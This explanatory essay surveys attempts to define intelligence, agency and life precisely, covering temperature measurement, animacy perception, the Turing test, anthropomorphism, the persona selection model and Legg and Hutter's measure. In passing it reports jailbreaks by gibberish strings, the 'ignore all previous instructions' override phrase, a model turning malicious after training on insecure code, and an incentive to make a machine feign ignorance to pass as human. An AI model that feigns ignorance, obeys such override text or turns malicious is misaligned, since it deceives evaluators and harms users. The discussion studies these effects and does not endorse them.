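# Defining intelligence, agency and life precisely enough to build them

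## What an engineering definition of a mind would have to do

Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of intelligence, agency and life but have not agreed on any. For someone who wants to build a mind, the useful kind is an *engineering definition*, one stated in terms of properties that a builder can check or produce in a system without relying on people's *percepts* of it. A percept is what an observer sees or feels directly, such as the impression that something is alive or clever.

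In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to give a mathematical measure of machine intelligence, and began by admitting that nobody really knows what intelligence is, especially in artificial systems that differ a lot from humans. Yet people use the word every day without trouble, as when they call a friend intelligent for getting an A in calculus, or a cat for learning when to hide. Someone can recognize such cases without being able to specify intelligence precisely enough for a programmer to build it.

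The British mathematician Alan Turing gave one reason for this in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He held that whether we regard an object as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object's properties. Someone who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour is little tempted to call it intelligent, while someone who has not worked out the rules may be strongly tempted to. Turing therefore called intelligence an "emotional concept". Both people are looking at the same machine, so the difference in their verdicts is not a property of the machine that an engineer could add or remove.

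In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He declined to answer the original question by studying how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", since that would turn it into an opinion poll.

### From warmth to temperature

In physics, people did get from a percept, warmth, to something a builder could use. Warmth is not a reliable percept. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into the same lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives this example.

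Early experimenters turned to thermoscopes, in which a fluid expands as it warms. A thermoscope shows that one thing is hotter than another but gives no number. It is unclear why anyone should believe it over their own hand, when the main reason to trust it is that it mostly agrees with the hand. Chang answers that a new standard only has to agree with the old one well enough to count as measuring the same thing. After that, people may use it to overrule sensation in particular cases, such as the lukewarm basin. He calls this back-and-forth epistemic iteration.

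To measure temperature in numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried the melting point of butter, the first night frost and the air of deep caves. Around 1727 John Fowler used the hottest water that a hand held still could endure, so his instrument still depended on a sensation. The boiling point of water also varied, even at normal pressure. After Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, it boiled at 112.2°C. Even thermometers with the same freezing and boiling marks give different readings in between. In an example from the NYU notes, a mercury thermometer reads 50 at the same temperature at which an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

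When three kinds of thermometer give different readings, one view is that there is no further answer to which of them shows the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Taken strictly, this means that each kind of thermometer defines a separate concept.

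In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained that even the air thermometer, the best standard of his day, gave only an arbitrary series of numbered points, because its scale depended on a particular gas. He used a theory of engines to define a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

Steam engines were already old in 1824, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot remarked in *Reflections on the motive power of heat* that people understood their theory very little and were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". Carnot asked whether there was a limit to improvement for every possible heat engine. In his account, heat passes from a hot body to a cold one and the engine draws work from the fall, much as a mill does from falling water. An ideal engine can also run backwards, using work to lift heat from the cold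 body to the hot one. If some other engine could get more work from the same heat and the same two temperatures, part of its output could drive the ideal engine in reverse. Everything would return to its starting state with work left over. That would be perpetual motion, so no such engine exists, and the limit is the same whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol vapour.

Carnot also derived a design rule from this. Heat does no work when it flows directly between bodies at different temperatures without changing the volume of anything, so a designer should avoid such flow as far as possible.

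Thomson used the theory to fix the size of a degree. On his scale, a unit of heat that falls through one degree yields the same work in a perfect engine wherever on the scale the degree lies, and the scale doesn't depend on any particular substance. He could also calculate how well the best possible engine would perform. With the boiler at 100° and ice keeping the condenser at 0°, a perfect one-horsepower engine would melt a little less than a pound of ice a minute.

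Both men assumed that an engine used up none of the heat that passed through it. Physicists later rejected that assumption but kept the limit on efficiency. A theory can evidently be good enough to build with even though part of it is false, so a theory of minds might also be useful to engineers before it is entirely correct.

### Three jobs for a definition

People want to use a definition of a mind to recognise whether something has one, to measure to what degree it does, and to guide the building of one. A definition that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others, though it is easy to assume that it will.

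Turing's test is a way to recognize intelligence. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007), who helped found the field and named it, thought that a machine that passed should certainly count as intelligent, but that an intelligent machine could still fail because it didn't know enough about humans to imitate one. The test also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, and failing it doesn't show an engineer which part of the machine to change.

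McCarthy uses digit span, the length of the string of digits a child can repeat back, as an example of a measure that doesn't help anyone build intelligence. It correlates well with a child's other intellectual abilities, so it is useful to psychologists. But a programmer could make even a very limited computer store and repeat digits in minutes, and the program would be useless for anything else. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* points out that Galileo likewise measured temperature in 1592, with air, water and a calibrated tube, without needing a theory of what heat was. Psychology still lacks such a theory for intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed in 1998 that there are innumerable intelligence tests and no certainty about what they measure.

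Engineers can build a working machine before they can explain how it works or say how much better it could be. Newcomen and Watt built engines that worked, but had no way to tell how far these fell short of the best possible. Turing thought engineers might likewise build a working thinking machine, largely by experiment, and be unable to describe how it operates. That would be a success of a kind, but its makers, like engine builders before Carnot, would have no way to tell which changes would help or where improvement must stop.

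### McCarthy's definition, and the psychologists'

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude everything else that helps achieve a goal. A crane's ability to lift more than a person does not count as intelligence, because it comes from steel and a motor. The definition does not mention humans, and McCarthy held that intelligence of varying kinds and degrees occurs in people, many animals and some machines.

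He did not think he had fully defined intelligence. In the article, which is a series of questions and answers, he asked whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, and answered "Not yet". Researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence but could not characterise in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

The word "goal" raises another difficulty. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises an essay in which Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, asks how anyone can know that a system has a goal, and whether a thermostat has one. A resident does best to think of the thermostat as aiming at a temperature, while a repairer does best to think about its parts. Sutton concludes, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that whether a system has a goal depends on which view is more useful to an observer.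 If he is right, McCarthy's definition does not remove the dependence on an observer that Turing noticed in 1948.

Even so, McCarthy's wording is more useful to a builder than the usual psychologist's definition of intelligence as an ability to reason, understand complex ideas, learn from experience and so on. Such definitions are reasonable for their purpose. McCarthy cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's hypothesis that all normal humans have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be things like speed and short-term memory. If that is even roughly true, a psychologist can say "understand" without specifying the mechanism, because every subject already has it. In McCarthy's view, computers have plenty of speed and memory, but only the mechanisms their programmers knew how to write.

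A programmer asked to build a machine that understands has to specify the operations it will perform. Dictionary definitions such as "comprehend" or "grasp the meaning" don't help, because they rename the ability she has to build without explaining it. The phrase "achieve goals" at least lets her write down a goal, such as keeping a room at 20°C, and check whether the machine achieved it.

### Starting with an imprecise definition

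*What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that builders should not wait for a better definition. It cites Bertrand Russell's view that people cannot start with precision but achieve it as they go. For example, mathematicians used numbers for thousands of years before set theory gave them a proper definition of a number.

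MIRI's most useful example is the self-driving car. Engineers never settled whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. The lack of a precise definition did not slow them down much.

The history of temperature supports MIRI here, since Carnot's theory would have been hard to develop without a century of thermometers. The car engineers also had precise measures of performance, as MIRI notes: accident rates, speed, the share of the time a car could run unassisted, and how often it got stuck. They could work to improve these and leave "self-driving" vague. MIRI thinks AI researchers are in much the same position, with plenty of precise measures of their own, though it is hard to know how much each gain contributes to the final goal of a generally intelligent machine. A working definition of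 intelligence is useful in the same way if it comes with things to measure that most people accept as progress. This holds whether or not the definition can later be sharpened into one precise concept, which some researchers doubt exists.

### The basic terms

Most attempts to sharpen it draw on a small technical vocabulary, and a thermostat is enough to illustrate much of it.

The *environment* is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs and receives its outputs. For a thermostat, this includes the room, the heater, the weather and anyone who opens a window. A *policy* is the rule by which a system turns its history of inputs into outputs. One such rule is to switch the heater on below 19°C, switch it off above 21°C, and leave it as it is in between. A policy takes a history because the current input may not be enough to determine the output. At 20°C, for example, whether the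 heater should be on depends on earlier temperatures.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For the thermostat, the number might be minus the distance from 20°C, so that 20°C scores 0, 18°C scores −2 and 25°C scores −5. Adding 3 to every score, or multiplying every score by 5, would not change any choice based on the scores. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so saying that one system got twice as much utility as another makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

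*Bayes' rule* tells a reasoner how far to change a belief on new evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose one thermostat in a box of ten is stuck on, and the other nine are each on half the time. You pick one at random and find it on. The chance that you have the stuck one rises from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%.

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding a prize in one of eight identical boxes takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. In general, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-1,024 event gives ten.

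The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, on a chosen reference computer. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record. McCarthy warns that this quantity is hard to calculate with, because proving that a given program is the shortest is an unsolvable problem.

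### A rock, a thermostat and a bacterium

Three objects make good tests for any proposed definition, because each is awkward in its own way.

A rock doesn't seem to be alive or have a mind, but definitions of life and mind can include it by accident. A rock has a policy, which is to do nothing whatever the input, and this policy is optimal under a utility function that gives the top score to lying still. A rock also outlasts every animal, so if being alive meant only staying in existence, rocks would be more alive than animals. A good definition has to give a reason for excluding the rock beyond our perception that it is obviously just a rock.

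People disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include a thermostat. MIRI quotes the engineer James Albus, who in 1991 asked for a definition that covers a range from a thermostat up to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. Piekniewski (2017), in *Intelligence confuses the intelligent*, uses the thermostat as a counterexample. If learning means adjusting internal variables in response to stimuli, and learning is enough for intelligence, then a thermostat is intelligent and so is nearly everything else, which makes the definition useless. Much of this disagreement arises because Albus wanted a scale, which needs a bottom end, while Piekniewski wants to separate intelligent things from the rest.

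A bacterium is alive, but few people would call it intelligent. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food. This is much like a thermostat, with a sensor, a comparison and a response, except that nobody set the bacterium's target and it makes and repairs the body that does the sensing. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) discuss nematode worms and shellfish that live fixed in one place, and argue that an organism with simple goals in a stable environment can thrive on simple strategies, which they call the "Resilient Idiot" approach. If the same is true of bacteria, a definition that treats survival as proof of intelligence will greatly overrate their intelligence, and a definition of life that requires intelligence will wrongly exclude them.

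## Why human intuitions about minds can mislead a designer

Anyone who watches *E. coli* swim under a microscope can see that it is alive without a measurement or a definition. This impression comes mostly from how the bacterium moves. Psychologists have found that simple movements also make lifeless things seem alive, so a designer who relies on this impression can be misled.

### What makes a moving shape look alive

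The best-known evidence is a film about two and a half minutes long from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They cut two triangles and a disc out of cardboard and filmed them a small step at a time, moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The large triangle goes into the rectangle, comes out and collides repeatedly with the small one. Later it follows the disc around inside the rectangle. At the end, the small triangle and the disc leave the picture, and the large triangle hits the rectangle's walls until they break.

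Heider and Simmel showed the film to three groups of undergraduate women. The first group, of 34, only had to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly as people and in two cases as birds. The remaining woman wrote about triangles entering rectangles, but near the end she too started calling the large triangle "he".

The second group, of 36, was told to treat the shapes as people. Their answers show how much viewers agree about what kind of people the shapes are, but can't show whether viewers see people in the film unprompted. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Asked why the large triangle broke the house, 34 wrote that it was angry and frustrated because the other two had got away.

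The 44 people in the third group watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the disc had come to a prison cell to kill the large triangle, and in another a husband and wife were arguing over a child. The shapes and their paths were the same, so much of the earlier agreement must have come from the order and timing of the movements.

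According to an essay in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Heider admitted in his 1983 autobiography that he had a hazy story in mind when he devised the film, so it was not a neutral sample of moving shapes. Many later researchers used the same film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, so the thousands of citations are weaker evidence that the effect is general than they might seem.

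*Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object* (2000), by Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman, tested whether an object can look alive from its motion alone, without a story. A single object crossed a plain field and, partway across, changed speed and direction at the same moment. Volunteers were asked to think of the objects as particles under a microscope and rate each one from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). Ratings rose with the size of the speed change and the sharpness of the turn. A small bar also looked more alive when it pointed in the direction it was moving. Tremoulet and Feldman suggested that people see an object as alive when ordinary physical causes would be unlikely to produce its path.

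Surroundings also affect whether a moving dot seems alive or its motion intentional. The manuscript *motion context and animacy* describes displays in which the dot turns just as it reaches a stationary rectangle. With the rectangle there, observers mostly stopped seeing the turn as intentional, even when the dot did not leave at the angle physics predicts for a bounce. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that surroundings can also strengthen the impression of life. They concluded that seeing something as alive may require crediting it with some minimal mind. If so, the impression combines life and mind, which a designer needs to keep separate.

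Schultz and Bülthoff (2013), in *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli*, made a dot that looks more or less alive depending on how an experimenter sets its motion. An engineer could therefore make something look more alive even though it is still only a dot on a screen.

Scholl and Tremoulet (2000), in *Perceptual causality and animacy*, reviewed evidence that vision infers causes and living things from motion much as it infers solid shape from a flat image. On that view, the bully in Heider and Simmel's film is like an optical illusion, so people still see a bully even when they know they are looking at cardboard.

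Few of these experiments could show whether the observers were right, because no object in them was really pursuing anything. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl avoided this problem in *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009) by programming one disc, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", among identical discs that moved at random. They varied how far the wolf's heading strayed from the straight line to the sheep. In one task, small groups of observers judged whether a display contained a chase. They did well when the wolf headed almost straight for the sheep, but much worse when it strayed further, even though it was still pursuing the sheep.

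In another task, the volunteers steered the sheep themselves and tried not to get caught. They did worst against wolves that moved directly enough to catch them but wandered enough to escape notice, which Gao, Newman and Scholl called stalking. So people can fail to notice that a program is pursuing them, even though they see pursuit in cardboard, where there is none.

Judging whether something is alive by how it seems to move gives the right answer for a rock and a swimming bacterium but the wrong one for a cardboard triangle. It is little help with a plant, which moves too slowly for anyone to notice.

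### Two wires that look like fear

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines, starting with some so simple that the reader can work out everything they will do. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. Each sensor is wired to a motor, and more light makes the motor turn faster.

Suppose a vehicle has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, with each sensor wired to the motor on its own side. If there is a lamp ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades, and to a bystander it looks afraid.

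If the wires cross, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel, the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up as it gets closer and crashes into it. Braitenberg called this one aggressive. In a third version the wires don't cross and light slows the motors, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and stops facing it, which he described as a kind of love.

The only difference between the fearful vehicle and the aggressive one is which side the wires end on. Someone who saw only the behaviour would probably guess at a more elaborate mechanism, such as a memory of past encounters with lamps. Braitenberg thought observers tend to overestimate complexity in this way, and called it the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. A builder works forward from known parts to what they will do, while an observer has to work backwards from behaviour that many different mechanisms could produce.

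This is a good reason for engineers to define fear or aggression by something other than how it looks. The law holds less well, though, for machines that nobody wires by hand. An engineer who trains a large neural network has built it but still can't say in detail how it works, so she also faces the uphill task of analysing it.

### The same model, with and without a character to play

Turing's test also relies on an observer's impression of a conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online through Prolific. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked which one was the person. An interrogator who can't tell them apart should pick the machine about half the time.

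One of the machines was GPT-4.5, a large language model from OpenAI. A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Jones and Bergen ran it with two different prompts, or sets of written instructions. The plain prompt told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They ran Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with the same two prompts. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

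| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona in a Turing test, it beat the real humans it was competing against, but without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. The network had the same knowledge and ability to reason both times, so the difference of 37 percentage points between the two versions came from instructions about what sort of person to sound like.

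In the test's defence, playing a character is an ability that ELIZA doesn't have. One can also fairly count a model and its prompt as one system, in which case the model with the persona prompt and the model without it were two different systems. But the persona prompt changed how the model's abilities came across to interrogators without teaching it to reason, and that change is enough to decide the result of a test that rests on human judgement.

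The interrogators' explanations fit this. They most often cited a witness's style of language (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and some could only say that it felt right. They tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in just 12% of games. They did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

Ignorance was one of the more reliable clues that a witness was human. Interrogators tended to be right when they chose a witness who didn't know something that any AI should know. An engineer who wanted the machine to score higher would therefore have a reason to make it seem to know less.

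Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. Such a measure matters a great deal for fraud and for some jobs, but it is much less useful to a designer who wants to know whether the latest change to a machine has made it more intelligent.

### Yudkowsky's argument

These experiments show people attributing minds to things. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a general argument for why this habit, called anthropomorphism, should fail with artificial minds. Anthropomorphism means explaining a non-human system by assuming that it has human thoughts, feelings or motives.

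People predict each other by, in effect, using their own brains as models of other people's. To guess how a friend will react to losing her job, they imagine losing their own, see how they feel, and adjust for what they know about her. Hardly anyone knows enough about neurons to predict her reaction from how her brain works.

Yudkowsky argues that people can use their own brains to model others fairly well because evolution gave human brains a shared design. If a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, each independently present in half the population, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or one in 1,024, will have all ten. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a working set would soon break up. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all the parts. People differ in height and temperament, but they have the same basic equipment for anger, boredom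 or a sense of fairness.

The third premise is that possible minds vary far more widely than human ones. Human minds all come from one species and one evolutionary history, while "artificial intelligence" covers any mind that anyone could build. It follows that the usual method will often give wrong answers about artificial minds.

Imagining oneself in a machine's place also fails without warning, because the answer feels no different from an answer about a friend. Humans all share the same mental machinery, so people rarely notice when they assume that a machine has it too. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 study in which Justin Barrett and Frank Keil questioned people who professed to believe that God can attend to many things at once. When the same people retold stories about God, they tended to have him finish one task before turning to the next, as a human would.

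Psychologists dispute the first premise, that people predict others by running their own mind as a model. Some think people use rules of thumb about beliefs and desires instead. The dispute has limited effect on the argument, because rules learned from dealing with humans would also be rules about humans. The evolutionary argument for a shared design is strong for complicated machinery, but it leaves plenty of room for differences of degree.

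The third premise is true but isn't enough to support the conclusion. Although the range of possible minds is vast, the ones people build might come from a small and familiar part of it. The most serious replies to Yudkowsky start with this objection.

### Beetles that were supposed to show restraint

Yudkowsky's best example comes from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, some biologists, notably Vero Wynne-Edwards, believed that animals limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their food. They thought that groups that showed restraint would outlast groups that overbred and starved.

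In a group whose members limit their breeding, any animal that breeds freely leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so restraint tends to disappear. Selection between groups can overcome this only if it is stronger than selection within them, which is rare in nature, though an experimenter can arrange it.

In work published in 1976, Michael Wade selected flour beetle colonies for small size. He founded each colony with sixteen adults, counted the beetles after 37 days, and in one set of colonies bred the next generation only from those with the fewest. Over several generations these colonies became much smaller. Adults were eating the eggs and larvae, rather than simply having smaller families. Wade's group also looked at fertility and development time, so cannibalism was probably not the only cause, but nobody who talked about reproductive restraint had it in mind.

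Wade's experiment showed that selection between groups can work well in the laboratory. It is also evidence about where people look for solutions. A person who wants a smaller population thinks of having fewer children and never seriously considers eating them. Natural selection has no such bias, and Wade counted only adult beetles, so any way of producing fewer adults would do.

Evolution isn't a mind, so the case supports Yudkowsky only by analogy. But the analogy is close in the way that matters to an engineer, who also sets a criterion and lets a search process find something that satisfies it. Imagining how a decent person would meet the criterion is a poor way to predict what the search will find.

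Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to predict what "AIs" in general will do, for the same reason that it is hopeless to predict what "machines" will do. But he saw the task as choosing one particular design whose effects the builder has good reason to expect. The builder therefore has to understand that design, and intuitions about people don't supply that understanding.

### Naming a program after what it should do

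Intuitions about minds can mislead even a designer who can read every line of the code. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that his colleagues would name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then assume that the program understood something. He called such names wishful mnemonics.

He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. He applied the same idea to the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s that he considered a rather stupid puzzle solver. He thought the name "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have spared people a lot of needless excitement.

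The remedy works on a thermostat too. Suppose its software has a variable called DESIRED_TEMPERATURE. If we rename it G0034, it is just a number that the program compares with a sensor reading, turning the heater on when the reading is lower. There may be a good argument that this comparison amounts to desiring 20°C, but anyone who makes it has to do so without relying on the variable's name.

Replacing key words with meaningless labels such as G0034 and G0035 is also a quick way to check any proposed engineering definition. If the definition stops making sense, it depended on the reader's own knowledge of minds, as dictionary definitions of "understand" do.

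McDermott's point has limits, because programmers need names they can remember, and a name that records what a part is for is useful when the part breaks. The harm comes when someone assumes that a part achieves its purpose because it is named for it.

### Humans as the best-studied example

One reply to Yudkowsky is that designers need an example to start from, and the human mind is the best-studied general intelligence. It is general in that people learn chess, cookery and calculus with the same brain. Any system that could do as much would presumably need to remember, learn from mistakes and work out the consequences of an action before taking it. Minds that differ in every other way might still share these abilities.

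This reply is an objection to the premise that possible minds vary widely, on the grounds that capable minds all face similar problems and so vary less than the premise suggests.

McCarthy thought researchers could learn something by observing people's methods, including their own, but that most work in AI involved studying the problems the world presents to intelligence.

A single example can't show which of its features are essential. Humans remember and plan, and they also get bored, fear death and care what others think of them. Someone who knows only humans can't tell which of these features any general mind needs and which come with being a social mammal.

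Goals, knowledge of the situation, planning and the ability to act can be divided among separate people or systems. A navigation app plans journeys to destinations its user chooses, and a company can take its goals from its shareholders and its plans from consultants. But because all four belong to one body in a person, it is natural to assume that an artificial agent will also be a single thing. A designer who makes this assumption without noticing rules out many designs.

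The human mind is most useful to a designer as a starting point for questions about all minds, just as the steam engine was Carnot's starting point for questions about all heat engines. Designers can then check their answers on other systems, including animals.

### Models that learned from human text

In a more recent reply, *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that reasoning about an AI assistant as if it were a person is often productive. They discuss language models, which Yudkowsky was not writing about in 2008. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

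In their account, a language model first learns to predict how documents continue. Representing what a character in a story wants and believes helps predict what that character will do next, so the model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", which refines one of these characters. On this view, it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers do with people in novels. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt fits this account, since describing a character produced much better results from the same network.

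The disputed premise is that the method works because brains share a design. Marks and colleagues accept that a language model's architecture and history are very different from a brain's, but they claim that learning to predict human text can produce enough similarity for human psychology to be a useful guide.

The best evidence comes from training models on odd tasks. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it started to express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This is easier to explain if the model learned to act like the sort of person who would slip security flaws into someone else's program, who is more likely to be malicious in general, than if training just added habits one at a time.

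One remedy is to make the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The broader malice then doesn't appear, and the same question also helps explain why. Marks and colleagues liken this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

There is also some evidence from inside the networks. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls this malicious behaviour and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns that control other traits in a similar way.

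Claude once told Anthropic's staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to believe that anyone trained it to say this, though Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the 2026 work, acknowledges that developers train assistants to seem human to some extent.

Some of what language models do doesn't look much like human behaviour. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while handling advanced mathematics well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, a version of Claude said no, then yes, and apologised for the confusion. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

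Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still trying to portray a human-like Assistant but doing it badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the reason may be that the novelist thinks so. This explanation is plausible in each case, but the theory becomes hard to refute if almost any inhuman behaviour can be blamed on a bad portrayal. A designer who needs to know what a system will do also has to predict the bad portrayals, and knowing about people won't help with those.

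Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user says that a coin will decide between two tasks, a harmless sum about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many variants, while the same model before its Assistant training was typically close to even. This is odd because the model was continuing the user's words, and if the Assistant is just one character in the story, it should have no influence over how the user's coin lands.

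Outside a conversation format, trained models mostly continue text as plain text predictors would, which makes it less likely that a hidden agent is controlling them. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued as though the request were a line in a computer file. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They add that "there is no well-established definition of agency", so the question may be badly posed.

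Much of the supporting evidence also consists of after-the-fact explanations, which are weaker evidence than successful predictions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may find human-like patterns inside networks more easily than other patterns, which would make assistants look more human than they are.

Even so, the reply limits Yudkowsky's conclusion. Reasoning from human psychology seems to predict some things about language models that a designer would otherwise miss. It does so because of where the models' training data came from, and there is no reason to expect the same of a system without that history. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go from a random start, without human games, pursue victory very effectively without drawing on any human character. As developers give language models more of this trial-and-error training, the human analogy may become less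 reliable. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could happen.

### Minds that people fail to notice

The biologist Michael Levin thinks that failing to recognise minds is at least as important an error as seeing them where there are none. *Against Mind-blindness* (Levin, 2025) compares our present understanding of minds to physics before there was a theory of electromagnetism. People thought lightning, magnets and light were different things, and they didn't know that most of the spectrum existed, because their eyes respond only to a narrow band of it. In Levin's view, people are similarly good at recognising minds in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds through ordinary space, and bad at recognising them anywhere else.

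Levin's main examples come from the growth of bodies. If an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a leg, the cells rebuild what is missing, wherever the cut was, and then stop. A tail grafted onto an amphibian's flank gradually turns into a limb. Levin uses the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and argues that the cells have some of it. People don't notice this by looking, because the process is slow and happens through changes in shape rather than ordinary movement.

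Levin disputes the lesson that readers often draw from arguments like Yudkowsky's, that the cautious course is always to withhold words like "goal" and "know". His own argument relies on minds varying widely, and he doesn't deny that people judge other minds by their own. But if people recognise minds by their likeness to human ones, they will also miss the minds that aren't like that, and a designer who is wary only of attributing too much mind to a system will make this mistake more often. The stalking wolves in Gao, Newman and Scholl's experiment are a small example. They were pursuing the volunteers by any reasonable definition, and the volunteers didn't notice.

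It is less clear whether the axolotl is another case. Levin describes regrowth as reducing the error between the present shape and a target shape, and a thermostat also reduces an error. This could mean that the thermostat has a little of the cells' goal-directedness, or that the word "goal" overstates what both do.

Levin's talk is also full of language that McDermott would have crossed out, such as cells that "know" what a proper limb is and molecular networks that have agendas. But he holds that a claim about a mind is a claim about which tools will work on the system, and that only experiments, not intuition, can decide it. For the axolotl, that would mean finding where the tissue stores its target shape, changing that stored shape, and seeing whether the cells build the new shape and then stop.

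## Intelligence as a quantity that can be measured

William James's definition, which Levin applies to regrowing limbs, lets an experimenter say that the cells have some intelligence, but not how much, or whether they have more than a thermostat. To compare such different systems, an experimenter needs a number that means the same thing for each.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most of these describe an individual that has to deal with surroundings it doesn't fully know, and can do so well or badly. Legg and Hutter condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave each part of the sentence a mathematical form.

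On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces instructions because Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to cover agents without language, such as dogs, which can't follow an explanation of a goal but can learn which tricks earn a treat.

In the formula, an agent is only a policy, written π. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of interaction. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment.

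When rewards are added up, which agent scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards by a fixed percentage per turn, but someone has to choose the percentage, and any choice gives little weight to tasks that take longer. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. V then always lies between 0 and 1, and the timescale can differ between environments.

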